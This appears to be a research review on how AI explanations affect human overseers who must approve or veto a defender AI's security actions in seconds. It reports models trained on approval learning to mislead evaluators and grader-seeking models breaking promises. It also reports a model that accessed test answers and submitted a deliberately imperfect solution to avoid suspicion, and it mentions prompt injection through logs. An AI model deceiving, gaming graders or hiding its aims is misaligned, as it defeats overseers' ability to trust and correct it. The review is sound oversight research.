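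A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the evidence doesn't bear on it. In the file-server case, suppose transfers of 40 gigabytes are equally common in thefts and in backups. The ratio is then 1 and the weight is zero, even if the size looks alarming. If 60% of thefts but only 6% of backups go to an address with no known owner, the ratio is 10 and the weight is about 2.3. An analyst who saw these weights would know to look up the address rather than dwell on the size of the transfer. The weights are based on past cases, so they may be unreliable for new kinds of attack.

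Le and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high from six facts about it. People who saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction, made better decisions than people who saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. They agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions and slightly fewer of its right ones. When the prediction was hidden and people saw only the evidence behind it, they missed more of the AI's right answers than people who saw evidence on all three prices.

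*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that the house-price display did not slow decisions. It also reports a new experiment on the same idea, in which showing participants evidence for and against each option brought no significant improvement, and they made little use of the evidence.

Benk and Miller found a clearer slowdown. In their word puzzles, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. The slower group was no more accurate, but it applied about the same standard of evidence as people who worked without AI.

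People who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, required less evidence in the test puzzles than in the practice puzzles. People without recommendations kept the same standard. If security analysts behaved similarly, those who worked with recommendations would gradually become more willing to call a transfer a theft. The results don't include rates of wrong approvals and wrong vetoes.

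### Arguments from two opposed AIs

An explanation usually argues only for the AI's answer, whereas in a debate a second AI argues against it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and then chose again. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants got arguments from a single AI that defended one statement, whether or not it was true.

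Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who heard from a single AI advocate, which is closer to an ordinary recommendation with an explanation, accuracy did not improve. It went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return towards chance. Judging by the percentages, the groups also had only 92 and 80 people, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be luck. However, people in another part of the study read debates before discussing them in groups, and their scores rose from near chance (52%) to 63%. This also suggests that debate helps, although the gain was not significant after the team corrected for multiple tests.

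Among participants who read a debate about the statement they judged, 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 chose the true statement, compared with 61% overall. An overseer's doubt after hearing both sides may therefore be a reasonable ground for a veto. The experiment can't show how many sound actions such vetoes would block, because neither AI in a debate was making a recommendation.

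Carro and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which debates helped people judge claims about a text that only the debaters could read in full, and others in which short debates did not help with similar questions.

### Formats for step-by-step reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting a language model's reasoning, using 50 participants recruited through classes at a university. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual problems in each format. The researchers then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted something earlier. Participants had to say which step contained the error, if any.

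| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without developed reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plain steps, with the level of agreement among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

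Plain steps did best on both measures of error detection. With the format most people preferred, a plan followed by a solution, readers missed over 40% of the planted errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms, possibly because the plan adds error-free text for them to search before they reach the faulty step.

The gap in finding errors is large, but the other differences are based on very few people. Thirteen participants preferred plans and 11 preferred plain steps. Each participant saw each format only once in the error task, so the difference in false alarms between plain steps and a series of smaller problems is about three people. The team also planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the six formats, which made the comparison uneven.

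A missed error resembles a wrong approval, and a false alarm resembles a wrong veto. But participants were looking for errors and didn't have to approve anything, so they probably read more carefully than a busy overseer would. The errors were also visible in the text or the problem. Plain steps would not help an analyst notice that a defender AI had misreported the size of a transfer.

More detailed reasoning can also increase wrong vetoes when the overseer is an AI. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught nearly all of the planted mistakes, however detailed the reasoning was. But as the reasoning grew more detailed, some of them rejected more correct recommendations, and in the worst case the rate rose from 58% to 96%. When people see explanations, they more often make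 the opposite mistake and approve wrong answers, so developers can't assume that a display tested on AI overseers will affect people the same way.

### Several candidate answers

Showing people several possible answers might stop them from fixating on the one the AI favours. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 online raters and 35,613 judgments. The 3,957 questions came from tasks that matter for overseeing AI, such as spotting deception or deciding whether an agent's plan is safe.

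Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from the language model Sonnet, each with a short reason. The team shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not just pick its first choice. Another group worked with Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The team used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

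With three candidates, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet got wrong but rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The pattern was similar on Gemini's smaller questions. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong and rose by 11.5 points where it was right, bringing overall accuracy to 64.5%.

Accuracy on the model's mistakes, like recovery in the LSAT experiment, is a stricter measure than a veto. The questions about agents' plans are closer to an approval decision. Raters working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with three candidates and 84.9% with smaller questions. Wrong approvals of unsafe plans therefore rose from about 10% to 19% with three candidates and 15% with smaller questions, while raters correctly passed more of the safe plans.

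Raters did not always choose the right answer when it was listed. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which reply a person had preferred. They couldn't see which candidate ranked first, so they presumably found that candidate's wording or reason more convincing. The students who saw ChatGPT-5's comments on every LSAT option did much better, perhaps because those answers were easier to check.

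Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited raters for each kind of help in separate studies, and they can't establish from their records that they assigned people at random. No group saw the model's answer without reasons, so seeing any AI answer, rather than the reasons, could have caused the drop. Raters with help also took substantially longer on some tasks but weren't consistently more accurate.

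### Independent judgments

A person who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't be swayed by it. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI.

The team calculated how this procedure would have performed on ten existing datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to fake hotel reviews. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Against advice with explanations, it was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three all used the hotel reviews, on which people scored barely above chance, so the second person added mostly random error. Nobody used the procedure live in these comparisons,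 and staff might take less care if they knew a colleague might decide the case.

The procedure improved overall accuracy but made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Compared with ordinary advice, it raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, the procedure would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

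Suppose two people and an AI decide by majority vote, each person is right 70% of the time, and the two people's mistakes are unrelated. When the AI is right, the vote goes wrong only if both people are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. When the AI is wrong, both people must be right to outvote it, which happens 49% of the time. A single person who never saw the AI's answer would have caught 70% of its mistakes.

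A company that feared wrong approvals more than wrong vetoes could let either person block the action. In the same example, the two people would stop 91% of unsound actions but also 51% of sound ones. Either rule requires extra staff. In Berger's datasets, the original procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sending only the rest to people takes less human work. Jain and colleagues tested this on their fact-checking task. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, out of 1,918, raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people also saw the AI's evidence without its verdict.

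Shi and colleagues had less success across their eight sets of questions. Accuracy would have been 78.0% if a rule had always chosen the correct answer when either Sonnet or the unaided raters had one, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. But none of the rules they tested could reliably identify those cases. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Rules based on confidence also miss the cases in which the AI is confidently wrong, because people never see them.

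### Displays that could fit into seconds

Most of these experiments gave people much more time than a 30-second veto window, in which an overseer has about 22 seconds to read and check. The table estimates which displays could fit, at a reading speed of four words a second:

| Display | Time needed | Fits into 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer before the advice | About 14 s extra in the alien puzzles | Only if the case takes a few seconds to grasp |
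| Forced wait | 30 s in Buçinca's experiment | No |
| Links to sources | About a minute more for people who opened them | No, but the decisive line of a log might |
| Warning that the AI's text contradicts itself | 2 or 3 s for ten words | Yes |
| Evidence for and against | About 20 s more than a bare recommendation in the word puzzles | Two or three short items |
| Debate between two AIs | 150 s for 600 words | No, but one sentence from each side would |
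| Plain steps | 10 s for four steps of ten words | Yes |
| Three candidate answers with reasons | 15 s for three answers of 20 words | Yes, but with little time left for checking |
| Two independent judgments | The time of the slower person | Only if both people are already on duty and judge at once |

None of these experiments tested a one-sentence debate or a ten-word contradiction warning, and shortening a display to fit the window may remove the part that helped. For example, people who opened a source could read the surrounding page, but an analyst who sees one line of a log depends on whoever or whatever selected it.

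An approval screen also makes it hard to hide the AI's conclusion, because a stop button next to "disconnect the file server" shows the analyst what the AI recommends. For the analyst to judge independently, the interface would have to show the evidence first and the proposal a few seconds later, and reviewing the evidence alone would take up part of the time available to decide.

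## Explanations produced to win approval

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If a company rewarded its defender AI according to how often analysts approved its proposals, it would be rewarding any explanation that won approval, whether or not the proposal was sound. Economists have worked out how far such a system could sway a perfectly rational overseer, and several experiments have measured how far AI-written arguments sway real people.

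### The most that persuasion can achieve

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone who controls the evidence can sway a decision-maker who fully understands what that person is doing. In their example, a prosecutor seeks convictions from a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30%.

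The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a less precise investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge is 50% sure that the defendant is guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

The same reasoning applies to an overseer who approves an action only if the chance that it is sound is at least t. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are sound, and suppose the system gains from every approval. If p is at least t, the overseer would approve everything without an explanation, so the system does best by revealing nothing. If p is below t, the system has to reveal something. At least a share t of the approved actions must be sound, and only a share p of all actions are sound, so the overseer can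 approve at most

p / t

of all actions. The system reaches this limit by arguing convincingly for every sound action and for just enough unsound ones.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 proposed actions are sound and the overseer wants to be 90% sure that an action is sound before approving it. The system can win approval for 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67 of the 100. That includes all 60 sound actions and nearly seven (one in six) of the 40 unsound ones. The overseer knows that one in ten convincing explanations comes with an unsound action, but still approves because 90% is enough.

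A 90% threshold makes sense if a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a right approval does good. The 60 right approvals then do 60 units of good and the 6.7 wrong ones do 60 units of harm, so the overseer does no better than by vetoing everything. If the explanations had exposed every unsound action, the overseer's approvals would have done a net 60 units of good.

The limit depends on how reliable the system is. For an overseer who wants to be 90% sure:

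| Share of actions that are sound | Actions approved | Unsound actions approved | Wrong approvals per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 5% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 67% | 17% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 89% | 44% | 8.9 |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

A more reliable system can therefore get a larger share of its mistakes approved. Once it is right more often than the overseer's threshold requires, it can get all its mistakes approved, and informative explanations would not win it any more approvals.

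These results rest on strong assumptions. The overseer is rational, weighs evidence correctly and has no evidence of their own. The system follows a fixed reporting rule that the overseer knows, and it can't change or hide a finding after seeing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the fixed rule with cases where something outside the persuader's control enforces it, such as the duty of American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. An AI model only partly fits this assumption. Training determines how it responds, and a company could estimate its reporting rule from past cases, but the rule may change with each new version and no analyst knows it exactly.

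Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the persuader more, so p / t is the ceiling for any system facing a rational overseer. An overseer who took every convincing explanation at face value could exceed that ceiling and approve all 100 actions, 40 of them wrongly.

Independent evidence helps less if the system adapts to it. Suppose the overseer has a check that exposes half of the unsound actions and never flags a sound one. If the system kept arguing for one in six unsound actions, the check would halve wrong approvals. But the system could argue for one in three instead, and after the check stopped half of these, one in six would still get through. Against a system that can adapt in this way, a check reduces wrong approvals only if it catches more than five in six unsound actions.

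### Evidence that a system can withhold but not forge

An older line of economic theory is more optimistic. It assumes that the persuader can leave things out but can't say anything false. According to *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that scepticism can then make the persuader reveal everything. For example, a seller with the best product proves its quality, because buyers will pay more for it. Buyers infer that the sellers who stay silent have something worse, so the seller with the second-best product also gains by proving its quality. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, until buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst product.

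The argument depends on buyers who can respond to each small difference in quality by buying a little more or less, but an overseer can only approve or veto. Titova and Zhang point out that when the choice is yes or no, a seller with an excellent product has no reason to distinguish itself from a seller with a mediocre one, as long as the buyer buys from both.

Suppose every theft and one in six backups send more than 30 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, and the defender AI truthfully reports that the file server has done this. With the figures above, the analyst can be 90% sure of a theft and lets the AI disconnect the server. The AI could also say who owns the address, but it gets approval in a real theft without doing so. Leaving out the owner when the transfer is a backup therefore doesn't make the analyst suspicious.

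Titova and Zhang show that when the overseer has two choices and the possible situations vary finely enough, a persuader who can only withhold evidence may do as well as one bound by a fixed rule, in which case the p / t limit applies again. Their model also allows full disclosure, which happens if the overseer treats anything short of proof as a bad sign. At the limit, the overseer loses nothing by being this sceptical, because approving brings no net benefit.

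Scepticism works only if a system can prove its case when the case is sound. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) refers to several papers in which forced disclosure fails because some honest senders cannot send a message that distinguishes them from other senders. It calls such information partially verifiable, and this kind of information is common in network security. A theft may leave nothing conclusive in the logs within 30 seconds, so an analyst who vetoed every action that lacked proof would let many thefts continue.

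The persuader also does not always need a fixed rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender investigates first and then decides which genuine findings to disclose. Under certain conditions, the receiver still ends up with the beliefs that Kamenica and Gentzkow's model predicts, because the receiver allows for the selective disclosure.

In these disclosure models, all the findings are genuine. A language model can also write false statements, and the people who read them don't calculate like the overseer in the theory.

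### Arguments for the wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured the added effect of an explanation when an AI gives deliberately wrong answers. In an online experiment, 589 people each rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. When the label was wrong, the explanation gave reasons to believe it.

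A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, increasing both effects by more than 40%. The team randomly assigned people to the two kinds of feedback, so this is good evidence that the explanations themselves caused the additional harm.

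The paper's best-known result is less secure. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones, but the team had not registered this comparison in advance. The result suggests that deceptive explanations may share the novelty and emotional pull of fake news, but a simpler account is possible. Someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little when an honest explanation agrees with them, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The result doesn't show that false arguments are more convincing than true ones when readers start out undecided.

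Some readers seem to have noticed bad logic. An explanation counted as logically invalid if its conclusion wouldn't follow even if everything it said were true. Invalid explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, which roughly cancels the extra effect of adding an explanation to a wrong label. Invalid logic didn't protect belief in true headlines. If this carries over to approvals, visibly bad logic might help an overseer resist an argument for an unsound action, but not an argument against a sound one.

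Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably harder to mislead. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation supported them. This doesn't contradict the dermatology study in which doctors resisted an AI's wrong diagnoses better than students did, because self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise.

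The participants rated their beliefs rather than approving actions, and they had nothing to check the headlines against. The team also kept only relevant, well-formed explanations, so unfiltered explanations might have been less persuasive.

### Training on human approval

GPT-3 argued for wrong answers because researchers told it to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions.

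The team trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge their outputs from before and after training. On reading questions, 35 experienced readers saw the model's answer and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and they could write and run their own tests.

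| Task and reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken judgments of either kind, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

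The models' answers became barely more accurate, but people approved more of them. In programming, approvals and mistaken judgments rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals were for programs that didn't work. If approval of working programs stayed the same, as these figures imply, d′ fell by about 0.5, a drop that a greater readiness to approve can't explain.

On reading questions, evaluators of the model that was trained on judgments of similar arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, reading an explanation never leaves the overseer worse off, because the overseer can always ignore it. Real readers don't have that guarantee if they misjudge how a system chooses its arguments.

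Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the readers' passages averaged roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), and at an ordinary reading speed, an evaluator could get through only about a fifth of that in three minutes.

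The untrained reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Contradictions may have warned readers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and training for approval seems to have removed that warning sign. Programs written after training were also harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong, though the model had never seen those tests.

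The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models, which date from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters, were far less capable than current ones. They were trained with automated stand-ins for human approval. For programming, the stand-in was two easy tests, chosen because the students tended to write easy tests themselves. The result still shows that training can make text more convincing without making it more accurate when the training signal misses the same errors that readers miss. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

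### Models that favour their grader

Later work has studied what models learn about the process that scores them. As long as the scoring rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They worked with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that used an automated grader and included no safety training.

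The team trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

A snapshot of the model from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. So during training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

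The team ran similar tests with harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. This trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over training. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

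These experiments are strong evidence that training can make a model pursue its grader's approval at the expense of what its developers want, but weaker evidence about human overseers. Nobody in them read an explanation or approved anything, the snapshots lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and most of the tasks involved code. A model could plausibly treat analysts as it treats graders if a company feeds the analysts' approvals back into training, because the analysts are then the grader. We don't yet know whether it would do so when approvals play no part in its training.

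### Motives missing from the stated reasons

An overseer could discount such a model's explanations if its reasoning trace showed that it was aiming for approval. The trace often shows this, but not always. In tests designed to bring the behaviour out, the o3 snapshots discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without mentioning the grader in their reasoning.

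Højmark and colleagues also review Anthropic's reports on its models' internal activity. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used software that reads this activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell. This indicates that unstated awareness of the grader had been influencing its outputs.

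These cases of unfaithful explanation show that a model can be aiming for approval even when its trace looks clean. They come from training and testing, though, so they don't show how often an explanation on an approval screen omits the model's real reason.

### Deception, selection and false evidence

A misleading explanation can arise from an AI that sets out to deceive, from training that happened to favour convincing text, or from an honest AI that received false evidence. The screen may look the same in each case, but different safeguards apply:

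| Cause | What is wrong with the explanation | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | It hides what the AI is trying to do | A reasoning trace or a reading of internal activity, if the aim shows up there |
| Training that favours convincing text | It makes a weak case look strong, perhaps with no sign of a plan to mislead | A comparison of past approvals with the facts |
| False evidence | Nothing, as an account of the AI's reasoning; the facts it starts from are untrue | A source that whoever falsified the evidence doesn't control |

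Højmark and colleagues mention a case that looks intentional. According to Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a test's answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anyone who reads a model's reasoning can catch this behaviour if the model writes it down.

The models in Wen's experiment showed no such sign. The team tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it had scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had secretly trained to write flawed programs. On the models trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. This suggests that methods for catching planned deception can miss text that training has merely made persuasive, though another detector might have worked.

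Both kinds of inspection fail when the evidence is false. If an attacker has altered the logs, a defender AI may honestly and faithfully report a theft that never happened, and an analyst who approves the shutdown does what the attacker wanted. Neither better training nor a more candid explanation would help. The analyst would need a record that the attacker couldn't alter, such as one kept by a different system.

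### AI against expert human persuaders

Current models are very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They didn't know which kind of partner they had.

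In the first experiment, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who moved them by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, so AI's influence extends to small decisions as well as opinions.

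Participants were also poor judges of whether their partner was telling the truth. Their sense that the partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. This is the study's most worrying result for overseers, because it suggests that they won't sense when statements in an explanation are false.

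Several features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to an approval screen. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, more than three times as many as an analyst could read in a 30-second veto window. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it delivered in that time. When the team limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent at a human pace, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

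Even when restricted to shorter messages, the AI matched those debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points, the largest effect of any human group. But it did so over an average of more than six exchanges, so the experiments can't show how much a single 28-word explanation would move opinions.

Policy questions also have no correct answer, so the results don't measure wrong approvals or d′. A person who changed their mind may have learned something true. An opinion about policy is also easier to change than a decision for which someone is accountable to an employer, though nobody tested that.

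When the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections but hardly for approvals, which take effect within seconds.

### Limits to persuasion and training for checkable answers

Marusich and colleagues found that their extremely persuasive explanations did not win more approval than less persuasive ones. But training a system on approval would tend to remove whatever readers object to, including exaggeration, so this result offers little reassurance about systems trained that way.

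The same difficulty is a reason to doubt that people will notice logical flaws. Danry's participants resisted some invalid arguments, but nobody had trained the model that produced those arguments to win their approval. Wen's evaluators did worse with a model whose training favoured arguments without obvious flaws. Teaching overseers to spot bad reasoning may help more against careless explanations than against those optimised for approval.

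A more promising reply is that developers can reward something other than approval. Wen and colleagues showed that rewarding correctness largely avoids the problem. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. People working under time limits also found these solutions easier to judge. However, the model solved fewer problems than it would have if the team had rewarded only correctness. In the same study, a model rewarded for passing off wrong solutions as right made people's judgments worse, so the benefit came from the choice of reward, not from the checking procedure itself.

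Both approaches need training cases with known answers. These are easy to get in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with the correct one. For security alerts, someone has to investigate each past case to establish whether it was a theft or a backup. The investigators can't rely on the AI's own explanation, because the training would then again reward the system for convincing people.

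## What the findings imply for a defender AI's veto window

No experiment tested security analysts under a countdown, so a prediction about the file-server case has to combine results from experiments that each resemble it in part. Nearly all of them showed people a recommendation with a reason, as the defender AI does. Some gave people very little time, and written explanations of hotel reviews stopped helping under a 30-second limit. Others, such as those on car prices and incomes, gave people too few facts to determine the answer, and in those, explanations mostly increased agreement with the recommendation.

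The best starting guess is therefore that the two sentences about the file server would lower the analyst's c and leave d′ roughly unchanged. The main reason for doubt is that explanations usually raised d′ in the vehicle simulations, but those participants could check the advice against a map, and the analyst has nothing similar.

### How the countdown differs from the experiments

Analysts' training should reduce wrong approvals when it gives them an answer of their own to compare with the AI's, but this protection is only partial. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In another experiment it describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

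High stakes could make human approval more accurate or less. Better pay helped people catch wrong suggestions in the mazes, but the threat of losing money only slowed the hotel-review workers. Employees may also have reasons to approve that paid volunteers don't. According to EDPS, operators may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to have been right, and some managers in Poland's employment service discouraged or banned staff from overriding an algorithm that sorted job seekers. An analyst who wrongly stops the AI has visibly let a thief carry on, but if the analyst does nothing and the AI is wrong, some of the blame can fall on the AI.

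Counting silence as approval almost certainly increases wrong approvals, although none of the experiments isolates its effect. An analyst who would veto 30% of the unsound actions they review, but doesn't get to one alert in five before the countdown ends, stops only 24% of unsound actions. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing autonomous cyber defence, suggests measuring the probability that a qualified person can override an action in the time allowed. A company could estimate this probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledged past alerts and how often the override controls were available.

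An attacker who shapes the evidence probably lowers d′. The attacker could falsify evidence or hide instructions to the AI in an email or a log, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote, warns of this risk. Nobody has tested overseers against an attacker who adapts to them. In the nearest experiment, deliberately deceptive explanations of news headlines changed people's beliefs.

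People may make different mistakes from the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites evidence that altered inputs which reliably fool AI classifiers affect people only under severe time limits, and then much less. If that holds for security alerts, a very short veto window would weaken one of the main advantages of human review.

Useful vetoes are rarer when a defender AI is more accurate than its overseer, which fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. As EDPS recalls, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then expect the operator to check the machine. People also check a reliable system less. Ghanem cites research in which both experts and novices became complacent and training didn't cure it, though their vigilance returned when the system's reliability varied.

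Except for training, these differences seem more likely to increase wrong approvals than to reduce them. Most would do so whether or not the AI gave a reason. The presence of an attacker is the most likely exception, because the AI's written reason can present planted evidence as a complete argument for the action the attacker wants.

### The cost of extra approvals

Suppose a defender AI proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unsound. Without reasons, the overseer approves 95% of the sound actions and 70% of the unsound ones, for a d′ of about 1.1. With reasons, d′ stays the same, but the overseer approves 98% of the sound actions and 82.5% of the unsound ones. The table also shows what happens if every action runs without an overseer:

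| Arrangement | Wrong approvals | Wrong vetoes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer without reasons | 14 | 49 | 93.7% |
| Overseer with reasons | 16.5 | 19.6 | 96.4% |
| No overseer | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |

Reasons prevent 29.4 wrong vetoes and add 2.5 wrong approvals. That is 11.8 wrong vetoes prevented for each wrong approval added, so the reasons reduce total harm only if a wrong approval is less than about 12 times as harmful as a wrong veto.

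An overseer who sees reasons stops 3.5 unsound actions but makes 19.6 wrong vetoes, so the company would do better without an overseer unless a wrong approval does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a wrong veto. Of these three arrangements, an overseer with reasons is therefore best only when the ratio of the two harms is between 5.6 and about 12.

Disconnecting the file server probably falls below that range, because losing a morning's work is likely to do less harm than a continuing theft. Locking every employee out of their accounts could fall above it, because a mistake might stop a whole hospital from working, and a veto may do little harm if a narrower action would still contain the attack. Using the same approval screen for both actions will suit at most one of them.

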